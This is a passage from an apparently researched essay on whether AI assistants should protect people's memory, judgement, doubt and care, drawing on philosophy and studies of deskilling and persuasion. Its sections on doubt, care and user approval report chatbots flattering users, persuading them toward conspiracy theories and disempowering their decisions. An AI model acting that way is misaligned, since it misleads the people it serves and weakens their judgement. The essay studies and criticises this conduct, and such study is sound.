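Yet people can forget a great deal and still have values. The English musician Clive Wearing lost almost all ability to form new memories in 1985, but he still greeted his wife with delight every time she entered the room. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease still hold convictions about what is worth doing, even when they can no longer follow the story of their lives. Something in a person has to persist for them to value anything, but it doesn't have to be the ability to recall events.

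Judgement is the ability to decide what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it. Someone who values both honesty and kindness still has to work out what to tell a friend about his weak first novel. Immanuel Kant argued that more rules would not remove the need for judgement, because people need judgement to see whether any rule applies, including a rule about when to apply another. He concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instructions. Even a believer who takes all his values from one book needs some judgement to recognise the situations it describes. This argument shows that valuing takes some judgement, but not that the judgement must be good.

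Doubt is the capacity to step back from a belief or an aim, ask whether it is right, and change it if it isn't. A person without it would still have values, but she could not correct the ones she adopted from her parents or from an AI assistant. Someone who has never doubted his faith or his love for his children clearly has values, though he may lack good grounds for thinking they are the right ones. Mill argued that people can rely on their beliefs only if everyone is free to challenge them, which is a reason to protect doubt even though people can have values without it.

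A person cares about something when it matters to her for its own sake, so that how it fares affects what she notices, feels and does. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour. Elliot did well on tests of intelligence and memory. He could list the options in a social problem and foresee their consequences, but said he still wouldn't know what to do. He felt very little, and his decisions about work and money ruined him. The case suggests that memory and reasoning are not enough to make good decisions if nothing seems worth pursuing, though researchers dispute Damasio's explanation and one patient cannot establish a general truth.

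The case that care is necessary is therefore the strongest, but it is also the least useful to a developer, because caring about something for its own sake is already most of what it means to value it. Boyd uses "care" more narrowly, to mean the attention people give to one another. He describes humans as rational but dependent animals who become autonomous through their relationships. Someone can care about mathematics and neglect her family, so an assistant that protects care in the broad sense may not protect it in Boyd's sense.

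### Judging well and aiming badly

Even if valuing required all four faculties, that would not make them the standard of value. Valuing also requires oxygen, but oxygen is not a standard for judging an AI assistant. A defender can answer that oxygen only keeps people alive, whereas someone who weighs honesty against kindness is already valuing. This makes the faculties more relevant than oxygen, but it doesn't make every use of them good.

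A person can have all four capacities and use them to harm others. A con man may remember his victims' stories, judge character well, question his own assumptions and care deeply about his daughter, while robbing pensioners to pay her school fees. In Book VI of the *Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to reach whatever goal one has set, which is admirable if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it is not. Practical wisdom also requires good character, so capacity alone was never his standard. Ratti and Graves raise a similar case about capabilities. Gaining the capability to become a hitman doesn't help anyone flourish, and Nussbaum needs the idea of human dignity to say which capabilities deserve protection.

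Much of the appeal of a capacity standard is that people with different aims might accept it. Requiring good aims too, as Aristotle did, could weaken that appeal, because developers would have to decide which aims are good. It would be better for the standard to judge only what an AI system does to people's faculties and leave their aims to them, subject to a separate rule against helping anyone harm others. The standard already covers some of those harms, such as fraud, which works by defeating the victim's judgement. The separate rule is still needed for harms such as burglary, because a burglar can rob a house without affecting anyone's ability to think.

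The argument from valuing gives people a reason to protect their own faculties, because someone who values anything wants to recognise threats to it and remain able to act on it. But this is a reason to have enough memory and judgement, rather than as much as possible. It also gives the student a reason to keep writing only insofar as writing maintains those faculties. If she stops writing but argues about books with her friends every night, her judgement may stay as sharp as ever. A reason to regret the loss of writing itself requires Aristotle's or Mill's stronger claim that exercising such powers is part of a good life.

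### Protecting faculties in people

Discussions of human capacities and AI often confuse the proposal that AI systems should protect people's memory, judgement, doubt and care with the proposal that AI systems should have these qualities themselves. The two are easy to confuse because a wise assistant seems likely to make its users wiser.

Ratti and Graves suggest a procedure for developers who want to protect people's capabilities. The developers first ask which central capability a tool affects, which for an educational tool is likely to be senses, imagination and thought. They then look at conversion factors, which determine whether a person can turn a resource into something she can do. These may be personal, such as reading skills; social, such as norms and hierarchies; or environmental, such as climate. A bicycle gives someone in the Netherlands more freedom than someone in a desert.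 A law that keeps children in school until eighteen may do little for girls in a neighbourhood that disapproves of educating them.

In the student's case, the assistant might offer her an outline and some questions. Whether these help depends on her reading ability, the time she has before the deadline, and whether her own work will look poor beside her classmates' machine-written essays. The assistant's designers don't control these factors, but they can find out about them. Developers who follow the procedure can therefore ask better questions than "is this good for human values?", but they can't use it to decide how much of one capability to give up for another.

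Ratti and Graves also warn that technology can change what people understand a capability to be, as social media have shaped how people think about relationships. Similarly, if a generation came to think that writing means choosing between drafts, students could report that they write as well as ever even though few could compose a page. Questionnaires would then miss the decline, just as they miss preferences that have adapted to poor conditions.

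Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind and one each at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a broader goal. They call alignment research's current focus on preventing harm "negative alignment" and compare it to psychology's earlier focus on mental illness. Positive alignment would add active support for human and ecological flourishing. Their definition of flourishing includes health, satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, so it covers much more than capacities. A system could make its users more satisfied but worse at judging, and the definition alone doesn't determine whether that would be progress.

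They leave much of that decision to the user. In what they call consented guidance, a person authorises a system to help her align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, but others must be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. The student could pick either at the start of her degree, but if she already doubts that she can learn to write, she is likely to choose the one that just follows instructions, so that she doesn't have to try.

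Boyd comes closest to the four faculties. The document, from the American Enterprise Institute's nineteen-member council, was published in summer 2026 and treats understanding, memory, agency and love in turn. Boyd assumes that people become what they repeatedly do. Each use of AI saves effort and seems to do little harm, and people notice only in retrospect that the small harms have added up. Boyd calls this risk "autocomplete for life", a phrase borrowed from Brendan McCord, founder of the Cosmos Institute. In Boyd's view, agency requires a person to work out what she is ultimately trying to achieve. Causing an action isn't enough, since software can order dinner on someone's behalf.

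Two of Boyd's cases show why faculties and capabilities need separate attention. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame, used ChatGPT to create practice problems in a format her screen reader could handle, and then succeeded in her required science and mathematics courses. She already had the ability but had lacked usable materials. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind prisoner in Louisiana, was preparing for a parole hearing when officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. State rules had made a computed risk score the sole criterion for a hearing, and a decades-old parole violation counted against him. Alexander could remember, judge and care as well as before, but his good conduct in prison could no longer get him a hearing. A developer who checked only whether a system weakens people's minds would miss this harm.

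Boyd begins from ordinary people's unease about such cases. He concedes that this unease may raise questions more than it proves anything, and he doesn't assume any one vision of flourishing. One of his closing questions, close to the student's own, is whether future students who never write papers but can survey and combine far more knowledge will have gained more than they lost. He doesn't answer it, which is reasonable in a document meant to open a discussion, but a developer who has to choose the assistant's reply needs an answer.

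The concern has also reached the Vatican, whose *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is devoted to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, a date that suggests a comparison between AI and the factory. Catholic teaching has long held that human dignity does not depend on ability. This corrects a possible misreading of the capacity standard, that people who have lost their memory matter less. One can protect people's memory and judgement because the people themselves matter, whatever their abilities.

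### Giving the faculties to the machine

The most detailed attempt to build such qualities into an AI system is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026. It describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement and good values to imposing strict rules. By good values it means genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them. It also wants the model to express no more confidence than the evidence supports, a modest form of doubt.

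Anthropic's reasons resemble Kant's. Rules don't cover every situation, and applying them rigidly leads to bad results. The company also argues from machine learning that narrow training can have broad effects. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help her, might learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about her needs. Anthropic admits that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

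An AI system with excellent judgement could still displace human judgement, and its excellence might make the displacement more thorough. Suppose the student can tell sound arguments from unsound ones 70% of the time, and the assistant 95% of the time. Whenever she wants the right answer, she does better to defer. If a year of deferring reduces her own accuracy to 55%, the gap grows from 25 points to 40, and she has even more reason to defer. She also becomes worse at noticing the one case in twenty where the assistant is wrong. Boyd quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick on the problem this creates for teachers, who must train people to check work in fields that AI keeps those people from mastering.

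Apparent care can have the same effect. Boyd retells the story of a college student who used ChatGPT for an assignment on the history of attention. She told her professor that nobody had ever paid such pure attention to her thinking, and that this had made her reconsider all her dealings with people. Perhaps her friends should listen better, but if she turns to the chatbot instead, she and her friends both lose practice in listening, even though no one has treated her unkindly.

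Anthropic anticipates part of this objection. In its constitution, it also asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves and to foster independent thinking over reliance. Because Claude talks with so many people at once, the company worries that nudging them toward Claude's views could make everyone think alike. A defender could therefore argue that a judicious assistant would know when to hold back, which is plausible because it takes judgement to tell helpful support from harmful dependence. Even then, the assistant decides when the student should think for herself, and she may never learn that it made the decision. She would be safer if it told her what it was doing and let her object.

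Its judgement also comes from a company with its own interests. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, objects that the constitution gives little information about how Anthropic uses it in training. He also thinks it avoids hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an environment in which people can trust what they learn. A conflict over dependence would be similar, since a company loses business when users learn to manage without its assistant.

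Systems can also protect human faculties without having anything like them. A quiz program that withholds each answer until the student has tried makes her use her memory, but nobody would say the program cares about her. It is also not settled that safety requires human-like motives. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that he helped write Claude's constitution but speaks only for himself. His earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argued that AI systems with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, giving a machine care and judgement is one way of making it behave well, and developers should compare it with other ways by looking at how each affects the people who use the machine.

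### A minimum or a maximum

A developer who wants to protect capacities must also decide how much of each is enough. Nussbaum sets a minimum for every capability, while a perfectionist might prefer to develop each one as far as possible. To see the difference, suppose someone could score the student's faculties from 0 to 10. She starts the term with 6 in each, and the minimum is 5. The scores below are invented.

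| What the assistant does all term | Memory | Judgement | Doubt | Care | Total | At least 5 in each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes every essay | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 21 | no |
| Questions her outline, then comments on her draft | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 25 | yes |
| Turns every request into a long exercise | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 29 | no |

An assistant that maximised the total would choose the long exercises, and the student would become an excellent critic who no longer cared about her subject. Giving care more weight would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the weight, and memory and care have no common unit, just as two people's utilities have none.

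Maximising human capacities also has no natural stopping point. Boyd admires orienteering competitors, who cross forests with only a paper map and a compass, but adds that our ancestors would have considered even those a shortcut. An assistant that maximised navigation skills would take away the map. If it maximised arithmetic and spelling too, it would also take away calculators and spelling checkers, and practising all these skills would leave people little time for anything else.

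A minimum avoids these absurdities, but someone has to set it, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum leaves the threshold unclear. A minimum also ignores losses above it. A gifted writer whose skill fell from 9 to 5 would still pass. Requiring the assistant to preserve her original level of skill would rule out this decline, but would also forbid a trade she might sensibly make, such as letting her writing decline while she trains as a surgeon.

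The most defensible rule combines these ideas by letting an assistant contribute to a decline in a person's capacity if she knows about it and agrees, and the capacity stays above the minimum. Her agreement counts for less if her judgement or ability to doubt has fallen below the minimum, so a minimum for these two matters more than one for handwriting or mental arithmetic.

### The student who may want to learn

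Under the capacity standard, the assistant cannot decide what to do from a single message. If the student wants to learn to write, the assistant should question her outline, let her draft the essay and comment on the result, even if she would rate a finished essay higher that evening. If she is a nurse who needs to pass one compulsory philosophy course, she already practises weighing evidence on every shift, so receiving a finished essay would do little harm to her judgement. It might also give her an evening with her sick parent, which counts because affiliation is on Nussbaum's list. The standard therefore provides little reason for the assistant not to write the essay. It does not settle whether she would be cheating, because that depends on honesty and fairness to her classmates, and the standard concerns only her faculties.

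Anthropic's constitution draws a similar line. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve. This is mostly a test of idealised preferences, but the constitution also covers cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. A capacity standard would help identify those cases.

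Usually the assistant won't know which student it has. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. Suppose 600 of them only need the text and 400 hope to become better writers. Refusing would leave the 600 without the text they need, while handing over an essay without comment wouldn't help the 400 improve their writing. The assistant could ask each student once whether they want a finished essay or help writing their own, which takes only a few seconds to answer.

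If the student asks for the essay, the assistant should write it, but under this standard it shouldn't assume her answer holds for the rest of her degree. Russell's assistant would stop asking once it was confident of what she wanted. An assistant that protects capacities has a reason to ask again after writing her essays for ten weeks, because by then she may no longer be able to write one herself.

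## What experiments show about memory, judgement, doubt and care

Nobody seems to have tested whether ten weeks of finished essays from an assistant would make the student a worse writer. The closest studies test other people on other tasks, from school mathematics to colonoscopy. To show that an assistant has weakened someone's ability, researchers need to know what she could do before using it, test her without it afterwards, and compare her with similar people who never had it. They need the earlier measure because someone who used an assistant for an unfamiliar task may have failed to learn a skill rather than lost one.

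### Memory

The experiment in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the student's case. Over four months, 54 people from a few neighbouring universities wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, another used a search engine, and the rest had no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen people came back for a fourth, in which the ChatGPT users and the unaided writers swapped conditions.

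In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two people in each of the other groups. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and electrodes on their scalps recorded the weakest connectivity, meaning signals from different parts of the head were the least closely related. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, although they were now writing by themselves. Kosmyna and colleagues call the drawbacks they see building up "cognitive debt".

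The brain recordings are the weakest part of the evidence. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that the original researchers counted a connection only where it was significantly stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean low brain activity. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna cautions that more connectivity is not inherently good or bad. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, her team describes the findings as preliminary.

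The gap in quoting is too large to be chance, even with groups of 18, but it may have little to do with memory. People who paste in a chatbot's sentences have not composed them, and may barely have read them. The participants would have been just as bad at quoting essays a friend had written for them, and that would not be evidence of damaged memory. Stanković and colleagues add that reciting a sentence is a poor test of learning, because understanding the argument matters more. They also note that people who used the search engine quoted as well as those with no tools, so relying on an outside source did not by itself make people worse at quoting.

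Only the fourth session could reveal a lasting effect, but it had few participants, and they wrote on topics they had already written about. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted better in that session. The paper's abstract reports good recall among people who had first written unaided and then used ChatGPT. If that result holds up, it would matter a good deal whether the student drafts before or after asking for help.

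In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up. A large replication project repeated one of their experiments in 2018 and did not get the original result, which is a reason for caution.

Better evidence on memory may come from teaching software, which has records of far more people. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor, a program that adjusts its problems to the student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems a chatbot could solve for them. They later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. This was not an experiment, and schooling changed in other ways over the ten years of records. The finding is also about knowledge students never took in, so it does not suggest that their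 ability to remember declined.

### Judgement

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an image-recognition system, which marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared only colonoscopies performed without the system, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

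Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A missed adenoma may become cancer, so even a drop of 1.6 points would matter.

The comparison was not randomised, however, and other things changed at the clinics. The doctors' workload rose by almost three quarters, to 1,382 examinations in the later period, 734 of them with the system switched on, and tired doctors may overlook more. Even with the system on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below their earlier unaided rate. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so this low figure suggests that fatigue or a healthier group of patients explains part of the decline. Deskilling may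 still explain the rest. A convincing test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system for months and then compare the two groups unaided.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook. A second group could also use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third could also use a version of the same model instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Everyone then took an exam without help.

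| Practised with | Score during practice, compared with textbook only | Score in the unaided exam, compared with textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the plain chatbot tended to ask for the answer. The tutor mostly prevented the harm. Pupils' practice scores more than doubled with it, but it did not make them better at mathematics. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong, so the trial can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy.

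A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 physics students at Harvard one topic in class and another at home with a tutor based on GPT-4. With the tutor, the students' median learning gain was more than twice as large, and they spent less time. The researchers tested them right after each lesson, so the advantage might have faded by the end of the year.

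Adults learning on the job face a similar choice between finishing a task and understanding it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. All the programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

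The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, summarises the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations, so the average programmer in the AI group scored below roughly three quarters of those without AI. The sample was small, at 52 people, and by a rough calculation the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. A pilot with 20 people had shown a larger gap. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

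The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without the assistant typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one for those who had it, and each error forced them to work out how the library behaves. People who oversee AI-written code need debugging more than most other skills.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

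| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find and check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

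Programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and scored 26 points higher. This is weak evidence that the student should also ask only about concepts, because the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with.

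In Bastani's trial, by contrast, the researchers chose which chatbot each pupil got, so its evidence that design matters is stronger. The April 2026 preprint *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests that people who have had AI help may also give up sooner on their own. The student needs persistence too, because she will have to get through some bad first drafts if she wants to write.

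### Doubt

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work. The respondents gave 936 examples of real tasks and reported when they had thought critically about them and how much effort it took. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. Many described their work as shifting from producing material to checking it.

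The survey cannot establish that AI makes people less critical. People who trust a chatbot to tidy up an email have little reason to check the result closely, so an easy task may explain both their high trust and their low effort. People also find it hard to judge how critically they think. The survey had no comparison group and did not test people without AI, so it measures whether they felt they had exercised doubt on a task, not whether they were still able to.

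*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which surveyed 299 science and engineering students, raises the related concern that students who trust AI and use it routinely may lose the ability to work without it, and then rely on it even more. A survey could not prove that this happens, but this one did find that more advanced students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more careful users.

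Conversation with an AI can also make people question beliefs they have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Few interventions against conspiracy theories have worked this well. The model seems to have succeeded because it answered each person's particular evidence.

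In a follow-up study, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked more than 2,700 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. They instructed the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. The model raised people's belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it. A later conversation that corrected the false claims undid the increase. The model was much less able to promote conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

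These trials provide good evidence that AI can change people's beliefs, but little evidence that it strengthens their capacity for doubt. Sound arguments should persuade someone with that capacity more than unsound ones do. Researchers could measure this by subtracting how far bad arguments shift a person's beliefs from how far good arguments do. If a model can shift people's beliefs equally far towards the truth and away from it, the difference is close to zero, and whether they end up with true beliefs depends on the model's instructions.

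Participants in the first trial heard specific facts that bore on their own reasons, and doubt should allow people to change their minds when they hear such facts. The trial therefore did not merely replace one authority with another. But nobody tested whether participants became better at spotting the next weak theory without help, which we would need to know to judge the trial by its effect on their capacities.

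### Care

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take a user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

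They then ran two preregistered experiments on how this affects people, published in *Science* in 2026. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version on ratings from 1 to 7.

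| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far the participant was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts but still clear after one short conversation. They also held after the researchers accounted for personality and attitudes to AI, so the harm is probably not confined to a few gullible users. A likely reason for the effects is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about their perspective.

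The study measured intentions and did not check who later apologised. It also had no comparison group of people who talked to no chatbot, so part of the gap may exist because the other chatbot encouraged people to make up. In that case, AI can help with care as well as harm it. It is also unclear which faculty suffered. A woman told that she did nothing wrong may love her sister as much as ever but see no reason to apologise, which would be a failure of judgement.

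*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that looked at slower effects. The 981 participants used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, every day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people.

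Headlines about the trial focused on this finding, but the researchers did not randomise how long participants talked, and lonely people may choose to talk to a chatbot for longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the random assignment shows only how voice and topic matter.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the comparison group that this trial lacks. It assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for three weeks. On average, the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had more influence on their interactions with family and friends. The average could hide harm to a few people and benefit to others, but it does not support the claim that companion chatbots generally make people neglect each other within weeks.

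In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely in the short term after talking to a companion chatbot. That is a real benefit, but feeling less lonely is different from being able to listen to a friend, and one could improve while the other gets worse.

### When users approve

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, sycophancy itself must have caused both the higher ratings and the lower willingness to reconcile. A company that trained its model on these ratings would be training it to make people more stubborn.

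In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict in everyday use. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by distorting her beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for her, or taking over decisions that ought to express her own values. In one typical pattern, people asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them.

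Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a reader can seldom tell from a transcript what the person truly values or what they did next.

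The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher rate of thumbs-ups than average, and this was consistent across subject areas.

Ratings were lower when users could see the damage. In some conversations, people said they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that someone had acted against her own values, or adopted judgements that weren't hers, received far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But approval was still above average when there were signs that someone had come to believe something false, because people who adopt a false belief don't know it is false and so have no reason to complain.

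These data have weaknesses that Cheng's experiments don't share. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from the rest. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People in distress may also give a thumbs-up more readily than people whose code won't run, though this is less likely to explain the whole result because it is consistent across subjects.

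Training on human preferences does not necessarily make replies more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the best. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. The reward model therefore did not show the bias found in users' ratings, but it did not reduce disempowerment either.

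Other studies mentioned above also recorded both what happened to people and what they thought of it:

| Study | What happened | What people thought |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | lower scores in the unaided exam | did not think they had done worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | lower scores in the unaided quiz | reported learning less |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | came to believe a conspiracy theory more | rated this chatbot above the one that argued against the theory |
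| Cheng and colleagues | less willing to repair a relationship | rated the chatbot higher |
| Sharma and colleagues, false beliefs adopted | acted on or accepted something untrue | more thumbs-ups than average |
| Sharma and colleagues, actions regretted | acted against their own values | fewer thumbs-ups than average |

People's approval sometimes matches what happens to them. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study noticed that they had learned less, and some said they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the library. They answered after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed. Approval seems to be most misleading where people have no such test, and where the chatbot affects the judgement they would need to notice the harm.

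A preferentist could object that a thumbs-up is a hasty judgement and that people might disapprove if they thought about it. Sharma and colleagues allow for this, but also suggest that many people may have a lasting desire to defer to someone else. If so, more reflection would not remove the conflict, because those people would knowingly choose the assistant that decides for them.

Their results also offer less support for a capacity standard than they seem to. They define disempowerment by outcomes, such as false beliefs and actions that don't fit someone's values, and they say it can happen without any loss of capacity. Someone who lets Claude write to her sister may still be able to write the letter herself. The direct evidence that approval can diverge from people's abilities comes from the Turkish pupils, who could do less on their own and did not realise it.

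### Offloading a task and losing the ability

A person who uses a calculator for her tax return has offloaded the arithmetic but hasn't lost the ability to add, although she might after twenty years. In much of the public debate about AI and thinking, people treat offloading as evidence of lost ability.

The phrase "cognitive debt" encourages this. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the metaphor goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time now and causes trouble later. Researchers now use "cognitive debt" both for a decline in one person's engagement and skill and for a team's fading understanding of its own software. A mathematical model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) separates two quantities that the debate often confuses: how well a person reasons without AI,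 and how much work she has produced with AI that she could not reproduce, check or correct. The student could produce a lot of such work in one term and still write as well as she ever did. The model is not based on data, but experiments should measure the two quantities separately.

These studies give little evidence that people lastingly lose skills they already had. Kosmyna's participants had trouble quoting their essays because they had left the writing to AI. Bastani's pupils and Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less of something new, which is serious for anyone at school or starting a job. Only the Polish doctors seem to have become worse at something they had long done well, and that study was not randomised. Shen and Tamkin also cite research on consultants without a technical background who could do data science with AI. The consultants lost this ability when they lost access,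 so the researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

Nearly all these studies are also short. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour, Cheng's participants had one conversation, and the OpenAI–MIT trial ended after four weeks. An hour is long enough to see whether someone learned a library, but skills usually fade over months or years. None of the studies tested how quickly people recover. If the doctors had returned to their old detection rate after a week without the system, they would only have been out of practice, which a clinic could fix with regular unaided sessions.

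Most of the experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. It isn't obvious whether newer models would have better or worse effects. They make fewer mistakes and can explain more clearly, which should help people who want to learn. But Shen and Tamkin expect worse effects from agents that complete whole tasks on their own, because programmers don't have to work out what to ask. In their early pilots, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a warning. People are likely to offload more to AI as it becomes easier.

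Even a proven loss of skill can be worth accepting. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on it. Suppose the student's essays earn 65 marks without the assistant and 80 with it, and that after a year of using it her unaided mark has fallen to 55. She gains 15 marks when she has the assistant and loses 10 when she doesn't, so her average mark is higher than before if she has it more than 40% of the time.

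This calculation assumes that the assistant's essays stay at 80 marks however little she understands. That may be true of a routine assignment, where nobody needs to rely on what the essay says, but it fails when she has to notice the assistant's mistakes, as the programmers had to when debugging and as a doctor has to when the screen marks nothing. The calculation also counts only marks. The nurse who needs to pass one philosophy course would probably accept the trade, but the student who wants to become a writer would be giving up what she came to university for, and the Turkish pupils' experience suggests that she might not notice.

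## Turning a capacity into a test or a training signal

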